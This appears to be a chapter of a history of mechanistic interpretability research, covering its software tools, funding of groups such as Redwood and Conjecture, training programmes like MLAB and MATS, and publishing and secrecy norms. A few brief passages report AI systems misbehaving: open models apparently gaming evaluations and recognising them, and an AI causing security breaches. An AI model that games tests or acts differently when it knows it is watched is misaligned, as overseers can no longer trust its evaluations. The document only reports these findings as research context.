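When Nanda began working alone, he missed Anthropic's internal software. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that ordinary machine-learning tools are built for training and running models. They normally return the output and discard most of the intermediate results. To change one of those results, a researcher can attach a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain part. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a hook raises the activations of three neurons in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". One hook is easy to write, but writing them for every head in every layer, across models that name their parts differently, takes much longer.

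Nanda built a free library called EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens. He modelled its main features on Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. One command runs a model and saves every activation under a standard name. The user can then attach a function to any of those names to edit, remove or replace the activation during another run, so activation patching takes only a few lines of code. Nanda says in the documentation that he wanted people to be able to enter the field without working at a company that had such tools.

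To provide the standard names, the library used its own rewritten version of every type of model. Any difference from the original could cause errors, and each new type took a lot of work to add, so support fell behind the models people wanted to study. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the biggest problem with the earlier versions.

NNsight, from Bau's group and its collaborators, left the original model code in place and let researchers intervene in it. This kept the model's exact behaviour but also its inconsistent names. Changes to that code could also break experiments. Dumas (2025) describes in *nnterp* how Hugging Face, the company whose software most researchers use to load open models, changed the form in which some layers returned their activations. Many interpretability experiments then went wrong without an error message. Dumas's library, nnterp, puts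 standard names on top of NNsight and tests each model as it loads. Those tests caught the change on the first day.

TransformerLens adopted a similar design in April 2026 with version 3.0, which wraps the Hugging Face model instead of rewriting it and supports about 9,000 models. Nanda had handed over the maintenance long before. Joseph Bloom, another developer, asked the software engineer Bryce Meyer to take it on, and Meyer says in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he did so part-time. Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, became the main maintainer in February 2026 and is building a tool that uses Claude to write the code for supporting new models.

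Other tools are now more specialised. *MURANO* (2026) uses nnterp and NNsight to combine several methods in one reproducible experiment. *vllm lens* describes software that is faster on very large open models but less flexible. In August 2026, Johnny Lin released the engine behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features (*Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin, 2026). The engine runs circuit tracing, steering and Anthropic's Jacobian lens.

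### Models, mentors and pay

Independents contributed more to the field's methods than to knowledge of the most capable models. The logit lens, Pythia and TransformerLens came into everyday use, and a mostly independent group ran the first thorough test of sparse autoencoders on language models. But nobody outside the companies could examine the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. Nanda needed access from DeepMind to confirm that Chinchilla has induction heads.

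Even open models were often too large for researchers to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Better open models were available by then, so they suspected that cost and engineering were part of the reason. They responded with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service backed by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps models as large as Llama 3.1 405B running and lets researchers submit experiments written with NNsight.

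In 2023 Nanda thought that a lab's private models and computing power mattered much less for mechanistic interpretability than for research on supervising advanced AI. This was reasonable for general questions about how transformers work, but it is less convincing for safety, because some worrying behaviour may appear only in large models. *vllm lens* cites work from 2026 that found signs that GLM-5 (750 billion parameters) gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) recognised them. Both are open models, and the work did not find the same in smaller ones.

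Mentors were also scarce. Nanda did the grokking study on his own initiative, but according to the paper, it would never have happened without the mentorship he had received from Olah at Anthropic. His success is therefore weak evidence of what someone without that mentorship could have done. He later wrote guides and lists of open problems for people without such training.

Pay was the hardest problem for EleutherAI. Connor Leahy, one of its leaders, left to start Conjecture, and Leo Gao went to OpenAI. In mid-2022 so little was happening that members wondered whether the group was finished. Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. With support from Stability AI, she began turning it into a nonprofit research institute and helped its main contributors find funding to work there part-time.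 Nanda had a grant for the first grokking results, but within about a year of leaving Anthropic he too was working for a large laboratory.

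## Money and staff

A grant funded Nanda's first results on grokking, and EleutherAI's volunteers were mostly unpaid. Groups with employees needed more money, which in 2022 came from four kinds of funders who could ask for different things in return.

| Source of money | Examples in 2022 | What the payer could ask for | What happened when the money stopped or plans changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own budget | DeepMind, OpenAI | Work that fits the company's plans | Managers moved people to other teams or closed a group |
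| Venture investment | Anthropic, Conjecture | A share of the company and, eventually, profits | Conjecture turned to products and a new research agenda |
| Philanthropic grants | Redwood, independent researchers | Progress reports, or nothing specific | Grants that FTX had promised never arrived |
| University funds | Bau's and Steinhardt's groups | Teaching and published papers | Professors kept their posts but had to find new grants for projects |

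OpenAI kept paying for interpretability research after it dissolved its safety group in 2024. Some of its interpretability researchers stayed and kept publishing.

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 series by anonymous critics. The investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The critics estimated that by mid-2023 a third of the staff worked on products, including a transcription service that seemed to them no more powerful than free software. They also worried that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. Many of its interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, left after it changed its research agenda.

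### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main philanthropic funder. In late 2021 its call for proposals on AI alignment offered up to $1 million per project for at most two years. Academics, company researchers and independent researchers could apply. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months and another at the end. The grants were not renewable, but Open Philanthropy might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones.

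Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote *Interpretability*, a section of the call for proposals that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published for Open Philanthropy. Projects had to translate a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand. Their methods had to work on widely used networks, avoid assuming in advance what a network computes, and have a plausible path to explaining the whole network. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser account of the whole.

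Researchers were a long way from reverse engineering a whole modern neural network. Olah estimated that they had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, more than for any other modern network. The largest circuit anyone had worked out had around 50,000 parameters.

Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for the whole call for proposals. It named 23 recipients, nearly all at universities, and listed five under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. If all 23 received equal amounts, those five would have received about $3.4 million in total.

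### Redwood's $21 million

Redwood received more from Open Philanthropy than all of those recipients combined. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021, when Redwood was new, and another $10.7 million in August 2022 to cover 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety work, gave $1.27 million. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, promised $6.6 million that Redwood never received.

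About a third of the $21 million went to Constellation, an office that Redwood ran and shared with other AI safety organisations. That left roughly $14 million for Redwood's own staff and research.

The Open Philanthropy grants were for general support, so Redwood could decide how to spend them. Open Philanthropy could still follow the work closely, because one of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board and many of its staff worked at Constellation, in space it paid Redwood for.

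The critics who wrote about Conjecture had examined Redwood first, in March 2023, and objected to this closeness. They reported that two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that a board member was married to another grantmaker. They thought these conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much money. They also thought Redwood had little reason to publish, since its main funder already knew its plans and unpublished results. Outsiders had only two conference papers and some forum posts to judge it by.

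The critics' other complaint was that Redwood produced too little for the money. They admired its paper on the indirect-object circuit, but rated it no higher than the grokking study or the Berkeley work on finding what a model represents as true. Two independent researchers had done most of the grokking study, and two PhD students the Berkeley work. They also compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley with about $3 million a year. Redwood had 3.5 times as much, but the critics did not think it had produced 3.5 times as much research. In the discussion that followed, they suggested that $4 to 8 million over two years could have bought research at least as good.

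Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that its output was too low. He attributed this largely to how Redwood was organised and managed, and said most of its expected value depended on producing more research per dollar in future. He also pointed out that the critics' total included the Constellation office. Without it, Redwood's funding was about 2.3 times the Berkeley group's.

One large Redwood project tried to make a language model reliably avoid describing injuries. It failed, and the critics called the failure predictable. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, replied that people can say this of almost any ambitious project once it has failed, and that critics had predicted failure for some of his own most successful work. He thought the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years.

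Neel Nanda thought Open Philanthropy would not have given much more to other groups even if it had not funded Redwood, because it had more money than it could place. In his view, it was short of people with the time and knowledge to assess applications. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had used up some of that time too. He was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded several academics he considered obvious choices, and he suspected a bias against universities.

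The comparison of output per dollar is weak because it sets Redwood against projects picked after they had succeeded and leaves out the cost of independent and student projects that led nowhere. The complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. Other donors could not see most of Redwood's research, so they had to rely on the judgement of Open Philanthropy, whose staff had personal and professional ties to the people they were judging. One defender replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible, which is a fair answer about the board but doesn't address the personal relationships.

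Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, continued to support it after it retreated from interpretability. It gave Redwood another $5.3 million in June 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *General Support* lists $1.1 million for research collaborations in May 2025. General support made it easier for Redwood to abandon research that was not working, whereas a project grant would have tied it to its original proposal. Employees had less security, and the critics counted around ten departures by early 2023, some in several rounds of layoffs.

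### The collapse of FTX

Money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, reached or was promised to three of the five organisations that worked on interpretability in 2022. Bankman-Fried was one of Conjecture's investors, and the Future Fund had promised money to Redwood. By far the largest sum went to Anthropic. Bankman-Fried invested $500 million for a 13.5% stake, partly because he shared Dario Amodei's concerns about powerful AI, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. This was about 25 times what Open Philanthropy gave Redwood in 2021 and 2022 in total, though it funded all of Anthropic, not just its interpretability work.

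In November 2022 FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange collapsed with $8 billion missing from their accounts. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Anthropic had already received FTX's money, so FTX's collapse changed only who owned the shares. Semafor's *FTX's big AI bet could help bail out customers* reported in June 2023 that FTX's bankers were offering the stake to investors. FTX's administrators sold it in 2024 for about $1.34 billion in total. The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, and the Ford Foundation.

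People who were counting on future grants were much more exposed. Nanda had helped one researcher get an FTX grant at the start of that November. Open Philanthropy set up an application form for people who had lost FTX money, and one of its staff worked full-time on the requests for the rest of the year. During those weeks Steinhardt sent that staff member a list of academics worth funding, and months later most of the academics had still not heard from Open Philanthropy. So the collapse also delayed money for researchers who may never have dealt with FTX.

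FTX's failure also changed how people judged earlier spending. At the end of 2021, Nanda had written that plenty of philanthropic money was available to anyone with a credible case for doing good alignment research, and that experienced researchers were scarcer. Many funders and researchers agreed. Even Redwood's critics, who thought it had hired too fast and expanded projects before settling on an agenda, conceded that these choices had been easier to defend before FTX failed.

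### Pay and headcounts

The critics also estimated salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023. They estimated that a research engineer at Redwood with little or moderate experience would earn $150,000 to $250,000 a year, someone comparable at a company $200,000 to $500,000, and an academic researcher $40,000 to $50,000.

The academic figure is what universities pay PhD students. Students in electrical engineering and computer science received about $45,000 at Berkeley and $49,200 at MIT. One Redwood engineer's salary would cover the stipends of three to six students, before tuition and other costs. Low stipends are a large part of why university research looks so cheap per paper, and the students bear some of the cost. Nanda gave low academic pay as one of his many reasons for not doing a PhD.

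Headcounts are less reliable than grant totals, and they often include people who did other work.

| Group | People | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, research staff | 6 to 15 | 2021 to early 2023 | Critics' estimate |
| Conjecture, whole company | 8 | March 2022 | Published by Conjecture |
| Conjecture, whole company | At least 22 | Mid-2023 | Critics' count from LinkedIn |
| DeepMind, whole alignment team | More than 20 | 2022 | Estimate by a reader of Thomas and Eli's survey |
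| OpenAI, authors of the paper on GPT-2's neurons | 10 | May 2023 | Published author list |
| Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, research staff | 10 | Early 2023 | Critics' estimate |

Only the OpenAI row is limited to people who had worked on interpretability, and some of them, such as Sutskever, clearly had other jobs. Redwood's headcount changed quickly. It peaked at 15 researchers, including people on trial contracts, or 20 with interns, and was down to 10 by March 2023.

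### New money in 2025 and 2026

The interpretability company Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Together, the two rounds come to nearly 13 times what Open Philanthropy gave out through its 2021 call. Goodfire has looked for customers outside AI safety, with partnerships in genomic medicine and materials science.

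Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company for at least four times its February valuation. A sale would have made one of the best-funded independent interpretability groups part of a laboratory whose models outsiders also need to examine.

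Anthropic no longer depends on investors as it did in 2022. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Grigera Naón, and in November it was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Even a large interpretability team costs little on that scale, so the company's priorities are more likely than its funds to limit the team.

Researchers outside companies still rely on much smaller sums. The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals by May 2026 for a pilot programme offering $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years. The grants are about the size of those in the 2021 call, *Interpretability*, whose aim was progress towards understanding whole networks. The aim of *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* is to find new ways to detect and reduce deceptive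 behaviour. Philanthropic money has shifted towards particular safety problems, as have the research teams at DeepMind and Anthropic.

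## How people entered the field

Unlike in most scientific fields, a PhD was not the main way into mechanistic interpretability in 2022. Most teams were outside universities, and few professors could supervise a thesis on the subject. Papers were hard to publish because the field had no standard benchmarks, so supervisors had reason to steer students towards topics that were safer for their careers. Many recruits also expected very powerful AI to arrive soon, which was a reason not to spend five years on a PhD.

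Neel Nanda, who has no PhD, half-joked to the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that his most important decision was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". In his guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he accepts that a PhD is right for some people and credits universities with giving students a supervisor. When he began supervising people himself, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. Newcomers who skipped the PhD had to find supervision elsewhere or work without it.

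### Guides, courses and hackathons

In late 2022 a newcomer could start with Nanda's annotated reading list, which sorted papers into four levels of priority and marked which parts to study, skim or skip. Only *Zoom In* and Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformers were in the top level. Nanda still advised readers to skim or skip the framework's material on eigenvalues and tensor products, because he thought they would learn too little from it to justify the effort.

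Nanda and Jess Smith also wrote a guide to the mathematics and programming that a beginner needs. They thought most people greatly overestimated how much they needed to know. They suggested learning linear algebra, for example, from either a textbook or 3Blue1Brown's free YouTube videos.

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gave readers something to work on next. One kind of problem was to train a small network on an algorithmic task and work out what it had learned, as he had done with modular addition. Another was to find out whether further training on a narrow task gives a model new circuits or only strengthens old ones. Many of these problems needed little computing power, and an interesting answer could become a researcher's first publication.

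People who wanted more structure could take a course or join a hackathon, a short event where teams build something. ARENA, a course in the engineering skills used in safety research, publishes its exercises online, including one on writing a transformer from scratch. Nanda still recommends it. He also thinks people learn more about whether the work suits them from a weekend on a small project than from weeks of reading and deliberating.

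### MLAB

In January 2022 Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, ran a three-week Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered to cover all expenses for about 20 people from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Twenty-eight people took part. By May several of them were working full-time on alignment, according to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Shlegeris and Nadeau, 2022).

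Buck Shlegeris got the idea from App Academy, a coding bootcamp he had attended at 19, and designed the curriculum with its co-founder, Ned Ruggeri. In his podcast with Greenblatt, he recalls that classmates whose first careers had gone badly, including a wedding photographer from Minnesota, worked extremely hard as a result. He had also noticed that beginners often got stuck on small technical problems but could keep programming for hours if people nearby could help.

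MLAB taught machine learning in general, with interpretability as one application. Shlegeris says about 70% of the purpose was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them well. Participants in the second round, in August 2022, rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at an average of 9.2 out of 10.

Participants' later careers are better evidence than their ratings. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of them now work on AI safety, though he adds that many would have done so anyway. ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that its biggest single source of staff was people who had taken part in Redwood's programmes or applied for jobs there. In 2023 these included three employees and two people on trial.

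### REMIX

Redwood Research's next programme, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), covered only interpretability. Redwood announced it in October 2022 and planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley that winter for at least a month each, offering to pay for their time, travel and housing. Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience, and Redwood particularly wanted people who had done experiments in any science, such as biology or economics.

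In the first week, participants were to learn Redwood's software and use it to repeat Redwood's work on induction heads, balanced brackets and indirect objects, covering about one topic a day. After that, small groups would each choose a behaviour of a language model, probably GPT-2 small, and try to explain it.

Redwood thought this could work because every group would have to run the same test, causal scrubbing, before submitting serious results for internal review. That would save reviewers a lot of time when checking dozens of beginners' explanations.

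Redwood hoped that comparing many explanations would show whether different models do the same task in the same way. Any single explanation might also reveal something of general interest, as the indirect-object study had. Redwood also wanted to find people to hire, and to practise running a large joint project in case alignment research ever needed a huge one.

In the announcement, Shlegeris guessed that the research alone would be worth the money spent. But he admitted that it was odd to put a large group of people on such a problem, so the decision rested partly on the value of training them. He also warned that studies of easily explained behaviours might become less useful after another ten or so. In groups of three or four, 30 to 50 people would produce 8 to 17 studies in a month.

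A Redwood researcher quoted in the announcement described the daily work as a cycle of noticing something odd, guessing its cause, designing a test and finding the guess half right. The researcher often felt the need to convince "some sort of imaginary adversary". One participant wrote afterwards that the month taught them life can be an order of magnitude better.

The anonymous critics who had questioned Redwood Research's funding concluded from conversations that many projects had too little guidance from experienced researchers and failed in foreseeable ways. This is plausible. Redwood had told applicants that its staff would direct the research by default, so participants did not need to bring their own plans. But it never had more than about 15 researchers, most of whom had little experience of interpretability. Even if all of them had supervised, each would have had two or three beginners.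 Participants could use causal scrubbing to find out that an explanation was wrong, but it did not help them decide which question to ask next or when to give up.

The critics also asked whether REMIX was worth running when Redwood did not intend to continue with the subject for more than another six months. In the podcast, Greenblatt says that he and Shlegeris had already become much more pessimistic before REMIX began. In its October announcement, Redwood had called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. The announcement also included Shlegeris's doubts, so applicants had some warning, but they could hardly have guessed that Redwood would soon leave the field. Participants who came to learn how to run experiments on a model could use that skill elsewhere, but those who hoped for a career doing the same work at Redwood were unlucky.

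### MATS

MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, took fewer people per experienced researcher. It assigns newcomers, called scholars, to established researchers who mentor them. In 2022 two university-linked groups, the Stanford and Berkeley Existential Risk Initiatives, ran it with support from Lightcone and Conjecture, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it.

For its winter 2022-23 programme, MATS let people apply to several mentors, each of whom could set different and sometimes difficult application questions. It advised applicants that one strong application might be better than several moderate ones. Mentors chose their scholars' first research directions, and MATS expected the scholars to develop their own later. Some scholars could stay for an extension.

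Nanda now runs one of the interpretability streams. The table compares the 2022 programme with the 2025-26 version he described in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*.

| | MATS, winter 2022-23 | Nanda's stream, 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Questions that depended on the mentor | About 12 hours of research on a problem the applicant chooses, with a written report |
| First phase | 6 weeks of training, 10 to 20 hours a week | 5 weeks online with pay, for about 32 people |
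| Main phase | 8 weeks full-time in Berkeley | 12 weeks in person with pay, for about 8 people |
| Time with the mentor | 1 to 2 hours a week | 1.5 hours a week for each pair |

The first phase of Nanda's stream ends with a two-week project in pairs. The people with the best projects, about a quarter of the 32 admitted, go on to the main phase. Scholars in that phase also work in pairs, so eight of them take up about six hours of his week in scheduled meetings. This is how he could mentor so many while working full time. Nanda says that scholars who are new to the field often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

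By July 2025 he had mentored about 50 people, mainly through MATS. 80,000 Hours reported that seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies, and that several others had government or regulatory roles. MATS explains only part of this success, because anyone who gets through a 12-hour research task and a competitive five-week trial was already likely to do well.

A mentor can also help scholars find work. Nanda thinks references, especially American ones, are so inflated that employers can trust them only from people they know, and MATS mentors often know the people who are hiring. This makes hiring easier but disadvantages capable people without such a mentor. Scholars who don't find a job straight away can apply for a grant to keep learning, and in 2025 Nanda considered Open Philanthropy's early-career funding the best source.

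Some young researchers from 2022 have since become mentors. Lee Sharkey, who was then at Conjecture, now has a mentor page on the MATS website.

### Four people from the early programmes

Arthur Conmy co-wrote Redwood's 2022 paper on the indirect-object circuit and also went through MATS with Nanda. By July 2025 he was running a Google DeepMind team that adapts interpretability methods for the company's products.

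Ryan Greenblatt came to Redwood to write teaching material for MLAB and help teach it. He and Shlegeris then began collaborating on alignment theory, and for a while they didn't work with actual models. Redwood later moved him to interpretability, and he stayed when Redwood stopped working on it.

Beth Barnes found MLAB useful for learning more machine learning. She went on to lead METR, which began as ARC Evals and became an independent organisation. METR mostly measures what AI models can do without looking inside them.

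The fourth is a young trader, whom Shlegeris doesn't name. He told the organisers of MLAB that he was very unlikely to go into AI safety, because he would have to give up a very high salary. When Shlegeris ran into him a few years later, the trader was working on safety at an AI company. Shlegeris jokes that the trader would have earned more by switching sooner.

### What newcomers hear now

By 2025 the field had grown from a handful of people to perhaps hundreds, according to 80,000 Hours. Nanda also changed his advice, and in his 2025 guide he tells beginners to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. They should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each before trying something more ambitious. He suggests working on these larger projects in stretches of one or two weeks and dropping them after any stretch unless they look truly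 promising. Nanda's reason is that people learn fastest from quick feedback, and they can find out within minutes whether an experiment ran properly but may need months to find out whether it was worth doing.

One exercise in the guide is to make a model's writing more cheerful. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model such as GPT-2 on all of them, and averages its activations at a middle layer for each group. The learner then subtracts the sad average from the happy one and adds the resulting direction to the small model's activations while it generates text. Another model rates the results for happiness. A beginner can practise reading activations, changing them and measuring the effect in an afternoon or so.

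Most of the 2022 problems involved finding circuits in small models, but in the 2025 guide Nanda calls the dream of fully reverse engineering a model "basically doomed". He suggests that newcomers study models in which researchers have planted a hidden goal, and models that reason at length before answering. He also warns that people catching up on the literature may start on a fad that has already passed, such as small improvements to sparse autoencoders. He even suggests that people motivated by safety look at less crowded subjects first.

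The guide's other main change is its advice to use AI at almost every step, including reviewing the literature, writing code and criticising drafts. Because models tend to flatter users, Nanda advised people to pretend that someone else had written the draft. He advised against using AI to write the code in tutorials such as ARENA's, because he thought people wouldn't understand it unless they wrote it themselves. When he wrote the guide, he preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro for explaining papers, and he expected the advice on AI to go out of date quickly.

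Nanda saw a clear improvement in his MATS scholars over about six months and attributed much of it to better AI tools. The tools were also starting to do some of the research. One scholar took a day to build an agent, based on GPT-5, that looks for differences between two versions of a model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that AI was bad at matching experts but fairly good at junior-level work, which makes it easier for beginners to start. It may also make them easier to replace, because employers can give the same work to AI.

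Nanda says applicants need evidence of ability that is hard to fake to get hired, and that the best evidence is good public research. He thinks it matters little whether the author was at a famous university or working alone. But his curriculum prepares people for independent research and often for academic groups, not for most industry laboratories, whose engineering standards are much higher. People there have to work in a large, complex codebase shared with hundreds of others, and learning to do that takes much longer than a month. Large teams therefore also hire experienced engineers who have never worked on interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team had three people when Nanda joined and more than 25 by July 2025.

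### Why some people left

Daniel Tan followed much of the usual route, then gave up the subject at the end of 2024. He built a circuit visualization tool at a hackathon and took part in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. There, he and a partner tried to extend a method for finding circuits made of autoencoder features, but he found the results mediocre. He later looked for the circuit that makes a small Gemma model refuse harmful requests and found little of interest.

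In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan blames poor mentoring, his own time management and his choice of problems, but above all a lack of motivation. He wanted to know what models believe and are trying to do, and improving the mathematics of feature extraction felt too far from that. He also thought the indirect-object circuit, by then two years old, was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. He was due to return to MATS in January 2025, this time with Owain Evans, who studies models mainly through their behaviour.

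Tan felt torn about leaving just as others were becoming more optimistic. He is only one example, and he had spent just six months on the work. But his impatience was not unusual, since about a year later Nanda's own team also turned from seeking complete explanations to practical questions.

Tan also complained that, while interpretability had taught him to distrust his own conclusions and produce a first graph quickly, it had taught him very little about training or evaluating language models, or about writing code that runs well at scale. This complaint matters more to someone choosing a career, because those are among the skills that large laboratories look for, and a newcomer who works only on small models may have to learn them elsewhere.

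## How results were shared

Job-seekers could follow Neel Nanda's advice to do good public research without publishing in a journal. In 2022, researchers usually shared a new finding with a few colleagues as a Google document, then posted it on a company's website or a forum such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which specialises in AI safety. They shared other findings on the chat services Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 this research rarely appeared in academic venues or even on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post papers without waiting for review.

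Researchers often shared results first with people at rival groups. Redwood, for example, described its induction-head experiment to researchers at Anthropic. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan ranked publishing outlets by how much effort each took and how many readers it reached.

| Outlet | Who read it | What it offered |
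|---|---|---|
| Google document | A small, trusted circle that seldom included newcomers | Comments from specialists |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Anyone, but with an unusually high share of people concerned about AI safety | Quick public discussion |
| arXiv | Researchers in general | Recognition in universities, where blog posts usually don't count |
| A top conference | A larger and more varied audience | Formal review and academic reputation |

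Nanda and Lieberum's work on grokking moved through most of these stages. A viral Twitter thread brought their 2022 post to academics who studied interpretability, and an expanded version of the post became a conference paper in 2023.

### What Distill had offered

Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits articles, once offered researchers something between a blog and a conference. It combined outside review with interactive diagrams, which a PDF can't contain. Its founders hoped that its status as a journal would persuade universities to credit people for clear explanations and visualisations.

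Volunteers ran Distill and spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. In July 2021 they paused it for a year, with the option of extending the pause indefinitely. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata helped write the announcement. Distill (2021) explained that the editors were burnt out, partly because their roles conflicted. They coached authors closely and then had to accept or reject the result. They also wrote many of the articles themselves. Some critics saw this as a sign of corruption, so the editors held back several pieces they thought readers would value. Distill (2018) had expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as the team grew.

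The editors had also stopped believing that the journal's status helped, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and the journal's status didn't persuade conservative ones. They thought most authors would do better to publish their own work and ask colleagues for comments, since people who choose their own reviewers tend to get faster and more relevant feedback. They wanted to save formal review for important or controversial papers.

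That December, Olah's team at Anthropic put its first paper on transformers on its own website. Anthropic says there that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill. The site kept Distill's interactive style and serial format, but no editor outside the company decided what appeared. Distill's editors had recommended a separate website for each project, partly because authors from other institutions might feel uncomfortable publishing on one organisation's blog. Anthropic's site belongs to the company, though it is open to collaborations.

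### What self-publishing gained and cost

The clearest gain was speed. Conjecture released its preliminary sparse autoencoder results ten months before Anthropic's own paper on the method came out.

Researchers could also share material that was too small or too rough for a journal. Anthropic's site has exercises, recorded talks that the team calls "very rough", and a description of Garcon, the internal tool that Nanda modelled TransformerLens on. From May 2023 the team released collections of short updates.

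Some of these notes reported that an earlier idea had failed. The team's theory of transformers implied that no single number in the residual stream should have special significance, since the model could store the same information along any other set of directions. Other work showed that some of these numbers do stand out. In March 2023 the team published an investigation whose conclusion might have been too tentative for a conference. It provisionally attributed this to Adam, a standard training method that scales the adjustment to each weight separately.

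The main drawback was that many academics never saw the work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the NLP workshop BlackboxNLP, eventually posted a public appeal to mechanistic interpretability researchers that began "We are interested!" He pointed out that they could submit papers to the interpretability track at any of the main NLP conferences. The newcomers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from mechanistic interpretability forums for a lack of interest.

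Whether a post was checked also depended on who happened to read it. Two readers corrected the first interpretation of the logit lens, but no editor ensured that every post had such readers. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argues that Conjecture's researchers often presented selected evidence in their posts without saying how confident they were, and recommends that Conjecture review its work internally before releasing it. Conjecture thought it had spent too much effort on polish, while the critics found many of its posts hard to understand. A good reviewer could have helped with both problems by asking for clearer claims and less polish.

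A reviewer from NLP might also have caught missing citations. The causal scrubbing team, for example, did not mention Geiger's closely related method. Such omissions can spread through tutorials. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular ones often begin their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so many newcomers never learn about the earlier work.

### The case for secrecy

Some researchers worried that too many people would see their results. Conjecture was concerned about "infohazards", by which it meant information that could help someone build very powerful AI sooner. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) divides projects into three levels.

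| Level | Who may know |
|---|---|
| Secret | Only people named on a written list |
| Private | Members of particular groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood |
| Public | Anyone |

Under Conjecture's policy, any new project that could conceivably improve AI's abilities had to start as secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, had access to every project. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked information on purpose. The policy also covered Conjecture's interest in a published method for training networks faster, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the method.

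Conjecture's reason for keeping secrets even from its own staff was arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why a company-wide secret is fragile.

The anonymous critics compared the policy to the way hedge funds separate their projects. They worried that only Leahy had a full view of the company, so employees might not know whether their employer was making AI more dangerous. The policy also made Conjecture's new research agenda hard to assess, because the company withheld the details. Conjecture told the critics that many people had expressed support for the policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one.

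Hobbhahn and Chan extended the question to the whole field in April 2023. Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve, and they thought interpretability research might directly produce a better AI design, inspire someone else to find one, or give developers tools to test changes faster. They also thought that methods more useful for safety would probably be more useful for building stronger AI. If so, the field's research may have been harmless so far only because its methods were still weak.

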